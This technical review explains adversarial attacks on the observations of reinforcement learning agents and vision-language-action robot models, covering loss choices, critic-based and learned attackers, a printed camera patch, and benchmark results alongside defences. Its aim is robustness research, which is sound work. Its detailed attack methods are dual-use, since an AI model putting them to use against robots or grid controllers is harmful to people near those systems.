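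An order in this system has three parts: whether to attack, which third of the map to go to horizontally, and which third vertically. The network has eight outputs for these choices, and a full label would mark one output as correct for each part. Dabholkar and colleagues found it more efficient to mark only the highest of the eight outputs. This label specified only one part of the order, but the attack still worked.

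In most cases the median reward over 100 games fell steeply, even at ε = 0.05. The exception was an A3C agent on TigerClaw, which kept most of its reward under much larger perturbations but had earned far less than the PPO agent before the attack. To test whether the algorithm or the poor training was responsible, Dabholkar and colleagues trained a PPO agent for only 1 million time steps instead of about 40 million, so that its reward roughly matched the A3C agent's. The attack had a similarly small effect on this agent.

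The attack rarely changed the weak agents' actions, so they don't seem to have resisted it because it corrected their mistakes. For the A3C agent, the actions chosen with and without the attack overlapped almost completely. Dabholkar and colleagues then sampled 10,000 random points within ε = 0.1 of one observation and computed the loss at each, using the agent's original action as the label. For the weak agents, the loss was mostly close to zero, which means they still chose the original action with near certainty. The fully trained agent's loss varied much more. The weak agents' kind of robustness has little value because it comes from having learned little from observations, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

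#### A weak agent that scores higher under attack

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) reports that some reinforcement learning agents did better under attack. The paper uses an open-source library, also called RoAd-RL, to test 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on a simulated moon landing, LunarLander, and a simulated motorway. The library's loss function takes only the observation as input, so the code has to supply any label the loss needs, most likely from the policy's own output.

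They ran each attack at budgets from 0 to 0.05, plotted the return against the budget, and divided the area under the curve by the area for the unattacked agent. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.8 means the agent kept about 80% of its return on average over the budgets. The table gives the LunarLander results without defence. SAC is an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and JSMA is an attack that changes only the most influential inputs.

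| Agent | Best average reward in training | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

FGSM hurt the DQN more than PGD did, although PGD took ten steps. Mohan and colleagues infer that a single step is enough to move the observation into a region where the agent acts differently. The step size may also have contributed. Each PGD step was a tenth of the budget, so PGD used the whole budget on an input only if all ten steps moved that input in the same direction, while FGSM always used all of it. Even when PGD raises the loss further, a higher loss makes the original action less likely without making its replacement worse.

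The PPO agent's return rose under all three attacks, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. They explain that the agent was already weak, and that small perturbations sometimes acted like helpful noise before its performance collapsed at larger budgets.

The wrong-label effect offers a slightly different explanation. If the agent's preferred action is often bad, an attack designed to steer it away from that action should help more than random noise of the same size. The published results don't distinguish the two explanations, because the benchmark has no random-noise attack and the ranking of the attacks is inconclusive. PGD helped PPO more than FGSM did, as one might expect if a stronger attack corrected more mistakes, but JSMA, the weakest attack on the DQN, helped most.

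The size of the gain is also uncertain because the score is a ratio. When the unattacked return is close to zero, a small change in points changes the score a lot. With one of the defences, which clips unusual observations, the scores under FGSM were −0.453 for the DQN and −16.6 for PPO. This suggests that PPO's unattacked return in these tests was probably small, so the score of 1.282 may represent only a few extra points.

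On the motorway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence, including defences that cut SAC's score by more than half. An agent that took the same action whatever it observed would produce this result, because no attack on its observations could change its action, whichever label the loss used.

### What fills y in attacks on robot models

Recent robot models have made the method useful again. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) ran FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack on three of these models in simulated tasks such as picking up a tin and putting it in a basket.

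The robot policy DeepThinkVLA outputs each movement as tokens, as a language model does with text. It divides the range of each of the arm's controls into 2,048 bins and picks one bin per control. The attackers first run the model on the clean image and record the tokens it ranks highest. They then alter the image to raise the model's cross-entropy, using those tokens as fixed labels. DeepThinkVLA also writes a short plan before it moves. The attackers keep the plan from the clean image fixed while computing the gradient, then let the model write a new one from the altered image.

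Each entry in the table is the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over 600 attempts. A simulator checks whether the robot has finished its task, so the scoring needs no labelled actions.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 75.5% | 49.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 35.2% | 18.2% |
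| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 87.7% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The assumption that the policy is good is reasonable for DeepThinkVLA, which completes 93% of its tasks without an attack. A single gradient step using the model's own tokens as labels cut that to 55.8%, and nine more steps lowered it by only another six points. The FGSM images used against RD-VLA were generated on DeepThinkVLA, so the labels were DeepThinkVLA's actions. The images still lowered RD-VLA's success rate by 24 points at the larger budget.

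A one-step test can make a policy look more robust than it is. Doubling the FGSM budget barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, but PGD at the same budget reduced its success rate to 18.2%. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to strong curvature in the part of the network that outputs the movements.

Tokens fit the problem imperfectly because cross-entropy treats every bin other than the label as equally wrong, however close it is to the label. If a control runs from −1 to 1, each of the 2,048 bins covers about 0.001, so moving to the next bin hardly changes the robot's motion. An attacker could therefore make the clean token much less likely while barely changing the arm's motion.

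Some multi-step attacks also use the policy's own behaviour as the reference. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a printed patch that an attacker places in view of a robot's camera. The attacker optimizes the patch in advance to drive the robot's movements away from those the model would produce without it, then uses the same patch for every task and scene. The attacker doesn't need to choose a particular wrong movement as a target or know the right one.

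Many robot policies output continuous values rather than bins. Comparing such an output with itself again gives a zero gradient, as it did for the assessor. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by using an objective that needs no label y. Their one-step attack moves in the direction that most lowers a critic's estimate of the return.

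## Attacking a policy through its expected future reward

Suppose the true Q-values of an agent's three actions are 10, 9.9 and 0. An attack that makes the agent switch from the first action to the second reduces its expected future reward by only 0.1, while a switch to the third reduces it by 10. When the label is the policy's own action, both switches count as success, and the loss function steers the attack strongly towards the nearly harmless one. Huang and colleagues' softmax turns these Q-values into probabilities of 0.525, 0.475 and 0.00002, so the second action receives more than 99.99% of the positive part of the gradient with respect to the Q-values.

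Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set one pixel at a time to zero in the input to Atari agents and mapped the two kinds of effect. One map shows how much Q-value the agent loses by switching to the action it now prefers. The other shows the cross-entropy between its action probabilities before and after the change. Dividing a map's L1 norm by its L2 norm measures how evenly the sensitivity is spread, from 1 for a single pixel to 84 for a perfectly even map of an 84 by 84 screen. For an ordinary Pong agent, the ratio was 49.8 for lost Q-value and 84.0 for the change in action probabilities. For an adversarially trained agent, the ratio for action probabilities was also 84.0, but the ratio for lost Q-value was 2.0, the same as for a map with four equally sensitive pixels.

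The cross-entropy map exaggerates the contrast because it includes the entropy of the original output, which adds the same constant at every pixel. Even so, the lost value is clearly concentrated in part of the screen, and nothing directs an attack on the output alone toward that part.

### Aiming at the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, use the action with the lowest Q-value as a target label. Writing a_w for that action, the attacker lowers

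J = −ln π(a_w | s)

For a network that outputs Q-values, they compute π with a softmax, as Huang and colleagues did. In the example, a step down this gradient raises the third action's Q-value and lowers the other two.

The softmax preserves the order of the Q-values, so for a DQN this is the least-likely-class attack from image classification applied to actions. The justification differs because, as Pattanaik and colleagues point out, some of an agent's wrong actions can reduce its future reward much more than others, whereas an image has no "worst" wrong class.

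The full attack tries many random step lengths along the L2 gradient direction, finds the action the agent would take at each point, and looks up that action's Q-value in the true state. It then keeps the perturbation that leads to the lowest Q-value. A simpler version tests random noise in the same way.

On two small control tasks, cart-pole and mountain car, the gradient version did the most damage, followed by the random search and then Huang and colleagues' attack. Random search would compare poorly on images, but an observation contains only four numbers in cart-pole and two in mountain car. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss, because only the top two attacks checked Q-values before choosing a perturbation.

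The worst action may also be out of reach. In the example, the third action trails the top one by 10, while the second trails it by only 0.1. With a small budget, an attack aimed at the third action might not change which action ranks highest.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) addresses this problem with a training method that computes lower and upper bounds on each action's Q-value under any allowed perturbation. It keeps an action only if its upper bound exceeds every other action's lower bound. The worst action is the lowest-valued one that remains. If a perturbation could move each Q-value in the example by at most 1, the third action could reach only 1 while the first could not fall below 9, so the method would discard the third action and choose the second. If the Q-values could move by 6, the third action would remain. Because the method bounds each Q-value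 separately, it can still keep actions that no single perturbation would make the highest-valued.

The same method gives more weight to states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values, where changing the action can reduce expected future reward more.

### Sending the critic's gradient through the actor

An agent that controls motors has infinitely many actions, so an attacker can't list them and pick the worst. Schott and colleagues give two one-step attacks for this case. Both move the observation x by an L2 distance of ε:

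x′ = x − ε·g/‖g‖₂

They differ in the gradient g. Let μ(x) be the average action that the actor outputs for x. The attack they call FGM_C moves this output towards a target action a, using

g = ∇_x ‖μ(x) − a‖²

In their experiments, the target is a random point within 0.00005 of the current action in each coordinate. This offset avoids a zero gradient, as the constant does in Inkawhich and colleagues' assessor attack. The full-sized step then usually carries the action far past the target. This version pushes the action in a random direction and uses no information about which actions are harmful.

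The other attack, FGM_QAC, gets that information from a critic q, which estimates the return from an observation and an action:

g = ∇_x q(x̄, μ(x))

Here x̄ is the clean observation, which the code treats as a constant. By the chain rule, g combines how the estimated return changes with the action and how the action changes with the observation. FGM_C would take the same step if its target lay a tiny distance from the current action in the direction that lowers q fastest. The critic therefore serves as a substitute for a label, because it determines the direction in which the attack pushes the action.

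#### Why the critic's observation stays fixed

If the attacker also changed the critic's input, it could lower q by making the situation look worse, without making the agent act any worse.

Imagine a controller that should release water from a reservoir at the rate it flows in. For inflow s and release a, let the critic be

q(s, a) = −2s − (a − s)²

so heavy inflow is bad in itself, and any mismatch makes it worse. The actor releases 90% of the inflow it observes. The true inflow is 1 and the budget is 0.1.

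| Critic's observation | Gradient | Observed inflow | Release | q at the true inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1.0 | 0.90 | −2.0100 |
| Held fixed | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.0361 |
| Changes with x | −2.02 | 1.1 | 0.99 | −2.0001 |

Without the fixed input, the attack makes the inflow look heavier, which improves the controller's performance because it responds with almost exactly the right release.

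Pattanaik and colleagues' published gradient for actor-critic agents contains this mistake. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* calls it a "glitch" and reports that the corrected form works better. Holding the critic's input fixed also helps in Schott and colleagues' setup, because the critic trains on clean observations and never has to evaluate an altered one.

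The attack can still be unreliable when the actor's action is close to the one that maximizes q. If the action maximized q exactly, a small change in it would have no first-order effect on q, and g would be zero, as with a reservoir controller that released exactly the inflow. Real actors are imperfect, so g usually isn't zero. But near the maximum, its direction depends on the actor's small remaining errors, and the attack still takes a full-sized step. Taking several steps helps because the action soon moves away from the maximum, where the gradient is more informative.

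#### Choosing the size of the step

Schott and colleagues developed these attacks for adversarial training, where an attack can be too strong for the agent to learn from. They give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the attack prevents the agent from telling where it is on the bridge, it will fall off however long it trains, while the same attack in an open field does little harm.

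They therefore train another critic to predict the return after an attack of a given size, and use the largest size that preserves a fraction α of the gap between the normal and worst-case returns. If the normal return is 100, the return at the full budget is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. On HalfCheetah, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good robustness over a wide range of attack sizes. Agents trained against a single fixed size were robust mainly near that size.

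### Attacks on PPO, which has no Q-value critic

PPO usually trains a critic that estimates V(s), the value of a state, without taking an action as input. An attacker can look for the observation with the lowest V, but this repeats the mistake in the reservoir example. It finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, and the agent's response to it may still be good in the real situation. The assessor attack by Inkawhich and colleagues has the same weakness.

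*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* tested the V-based attack on a PPO agent that makes a simulated humanoid walk. The agent's average return was 5,271 without the attack and 5,495 with it, so the attack did no measurable harm.

The paper's alternative, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic for the fixed policy. The attacker runs the policy, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits Q-values by reducing the TD error. A second term in the loss penalizes large changes in the Q-value within a small range around each recorded action. Without this term, the network could have false dips in value near the agent's usual actions, and the attack's gradient would follow them. The attacker then uses gradient descent to lower the new critic's Q-value, keeping the critic's state input fixed. Against the same humanoid agent, this attack cut the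 return to 1,036.

### Moving the whole action distribution

The same paper also proposes the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which needs no critic. It looks for the observation x′ that maximizes KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x′)), starting with some noise because the gradient is zero at x. Many policies for continuous control output a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ doesn't depend on the observation. The divergence is then

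½ (μ(x) − μ(x′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ(x′))

so the attack moves the average action as far as it can, measured against the policy's usual spread.

MAD reduced the humanoid's return to 1,140, close to the result for Robust Sarsa. On Walker2d, a simpler walking robot, MAD reduced the return only from 4,620 to 4,469, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 914 within the same budget. The Walker2d agent could evidently tolerate the changes that MAD produced.

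The theoretical case for MAD is a bound on the damage. If no allowed perturbation changes the policy's action probabilities by more than D in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), then the best attack lowers the value of any state by at most

2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max·D

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 this comes to about 19,800·R_max·D. No attack can lower a discounted return by more than 200·R_max at that γ, so the bound tells us nothing once D exceeds about 0.01.

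It is also an upper bound, so a small change in the policy guarantees limited damage, but a large change may do none. It therefore supports a defence better than an attack, and the paper uses it to justify penalizing the KL divergence under perturbation during training. For the humanoid, this raised the lowest return under five attacks from 884 to 6,074. An agent trained against the V-based attack on half of the steps earned only 234 even without an attack.

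#### Distribution-aware PGD

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, also compare whole distributions. They criticize attacks that sample one action from the clean policy and one from the attacked policy, then increase the squared difference between them. Early in the attack, the two policies are almost the same, so the difference comes mostly from random sampling, and successive steps can push the action in opposite directions.

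Their attack, DAPGD, replaces the sampled difference with the Bhattacharyya distance:

−ln ∫ √( π(a | x′) π(a | x) ) da

The distance grows as the distributions overlap less. DAPGD adds a little noise to the observation, then takes 50 or 100 steps along the sign of the gradient. TPGD is the KL attack from TRADES. The table shows average rewards for TRPO agents driving a simulated car, with 100 steps for each iterative attack.

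| Attack | Reach a goal | Drive in a circle | Press buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.04 | 42.14 | 9.15 |
| FGSM | 23.06 | 40.89 | 7.48 |
| PGD on sampled actions | 22.96 | 40.89 | 6.97 |
| TPGD | 20.65 | 33.75 | 6.95 |
| DAPGD | 19.97 | 33.47 | 5.38 |

The circle task provides the clearest support for using the whole action distribution. PGD on sampled actions reduced the reward by about one point, while TPGD and DAPGD each reduced it by more than eight.

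The evidence that the Bhattacharyya distance is better than KL is much weaker. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so the gradients have the same signs and both losses produce the same attack from the same starting point. Duan and colleagues report that the Bhattacharyya distance beat KL in a direct comparison on the button task. If the policy's covariance doesn't depend on the observation, as in many TRPO implementations, that advantage must come from noise or from some other difference in the code. DAPGD and TPGD nearly tied on the circle and button tasks at 100 steps when the agents had been trained against PGD.

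### The attacker's own decision problem

Even a perfect critic can mislead an attacker who plans to interfere more than once, because its Q-values give the expected reward if the policy acts normally after the current action.

Suppose a robot can take a main road, a bridge or a detour, with returns of 10, 8 and 6 if nobody interferes again. An attacker who follows the critic sends the robot on the detour, which lowers its return by 4. But if a second attack would make the robot fall off the bridge, for a return of 0, and nothing can go wrong on the detour, the attacker would do more damage by choosing the bridge.

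*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* turns this into an equation. For a fixed policy π, the value of a state under the best attack satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over x′ of Σ_a π(a | x′) · average of [ r + γ·Ṽ(s_next) ]

where x′ ranges over the observations the attacker may show the agent in state s. The policy acts on x′, but the reward r and the next state depend on the true state s. Because Ṽ appears on both sides, the attacker's choice now takes later attacks into account. The paper proves that the equation has a single solution, which repeated updates will reach.

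This is the same kind of equation that an ordinary agent solves. The attacker's actions are the altered observations, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the attacked policy is part of its environment. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the attacker's goal in the same way and lets the attacker choose perturbations at random, although the earlier paper shows that the best attacker does not need randomness.

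#### Learned attackers

The attacker faces a reinforcement learning problem, so it can use reinforcement learning to solve it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains an attacking network that reads the observation and outputs a perturbation. The network's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. This method needs no gradients from the agent's policy, but it needs many training episodes.

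Learning a perturbation directly is hard when observations are large. For the Atari networks described earlier, the attacker would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. A later method, PA-AD, uses reinforcement learning to train a "director" that chooses how the policy's action should change, then uses gradient steps to find an observation that produces the change. The director supplies the target, as a label does in an image attack, but it learns which target to choose based on the returns that follow.

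In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran most of these attacks on the same ordinarily trained agents. The table gives average returns on four simulated robots. SA-RL is the attacker that learns its perturbations directly.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
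| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Critic | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

On every robot, the better of the two learned attackers did more damage than any attack with a fixed loss. On Ant, PA-AD reduced the agent's return from 5,381 to a large negative value, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,097. A tester who tried only the critic attack would have concluded that the Walker2d and Ant agents were fairly robust.

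However, the learned attackers don't reach the true optimum. An optimal attacker would do at least as much damage as any other attacker with the same budget, yet PA-AD did less damage than Robust Sarsa on Hopper. SA-RL's results on Walker2d also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,079. Li and colleagues therefore report the lowest return under any of the attacks as well as the result for each attack.

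#### Is there a best policy under attack?

An attacker this strong also makes the agent's goal less clear. The paper that introduced Ṽ describes a three-state environment in which an attacker can swap the observations so that the normally optimal policy always acts wrongly and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random does better because its actions don't depend on its observations. In some environments, no policy is best in every state under attack.

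Li and colleagues allow only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. This resembles the usual assumption that a small perturbation doesn't change an image's true label. Under this restriction, the policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal under attack, but training doesn't reliably find it. The Ant agent they trained against strong attacks still earned a return of 1,648 under the worst attack, but it earned only 1,709 without an attack.

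### When the critic is wrong or missing

Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the agent has trained long enough for its Q-values to be close to optimal, and they concede that nobody has proved this for deep networks. An attacker needs slightly different values, those of each action if this particular policy continues afterwards. With an accurate critic of that kind, the attacker could tell when the policy's choice is bad and leave it unchanged.

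A DQN's own Q-values can't show that its policy chose the wrong action, because the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the previous section's example, the true Q-values are 2 and 10 and the policy picks the first action. The network must have given the second action a lower Q-value, so an attack that targets the "worst" action would push the agent towards the better one. For a DQN, a worst-action target therefore depends on the network's own estimates just as much as a pseudo-label does. A separately trained critic, like the one in Robust Sarsa, could assign a higher value to an action the policy didn't choose.

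Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, provide a case where estimated and actual harm diverge. Their agent, a variant of DQN, controls voltage in a simulated electricity network once an hour. The attacks alter its voltage readings to steer it towards the action with the lowest Q-value. (The printed formula climbs a loss that measures the distance from this target, which would steer the agent away from it, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.)

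| Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per episode | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Average fall in estimated Q-value | – | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Voltage violations in 50 episodes | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

PGD lowered the estimated Q-values twice as much as FGSM did, but FGSM reduced the reward more. This could be because the Q-values were inaccurate, or because they assume the policy acts normally after each step, when in fact the attack continued. PGD caused far more voltage violations, but the reward also counts power losses and the cost of operating the equipment. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to lower the total reward or cause unsafe voltages.

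#### Building an objective from recordings

The attacker may also have no access to the agent's critic, its weights or even its rewards. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, consider an attacker who has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in a matching environment. From these, the attacker trains three networks:

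- a surrogate policy π̂ that learns the same task,
- a model f that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action,
- a score c that separates the observations in the safe recordings from those that the surrogate policy visits during training.

The attack looks for the perturbation η that maximizes c( f(x, π̂(x + η)) ), the score of the predicted next observation. The model f receives the clean observation x, for the same reason that Schott and colleagues hold their critic's input fixed.

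Fan and colleagues tested their attack on five simulated driving and flying tasks, at three budgets each, and measured how often the agent broke its safety rules. In 7 of the 15 cases, their attack caused more violations than both of the attacks that used the agent's own critics. The median attack was about as strong with recordings of a different agent doing the same task as with recordings of the agent under attack.

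They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering the encoded camera image and speed readings that the policy received. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. An attack that used the robot's own safety critic succeeded in only 3 of 10 runs, because the critic was "nearly flat" within the budget and its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. That critic estimated the value of a state without taking an action as input, so the result may be specific to this kind of critic.

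Expected reward can be a poor measure of harm in these tasks, because the most dangerous attack can look like the weakest when judged by return alone. On one drone task, the average return under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the budget grew, while safety violations rose from about 9 to 256 per episode.
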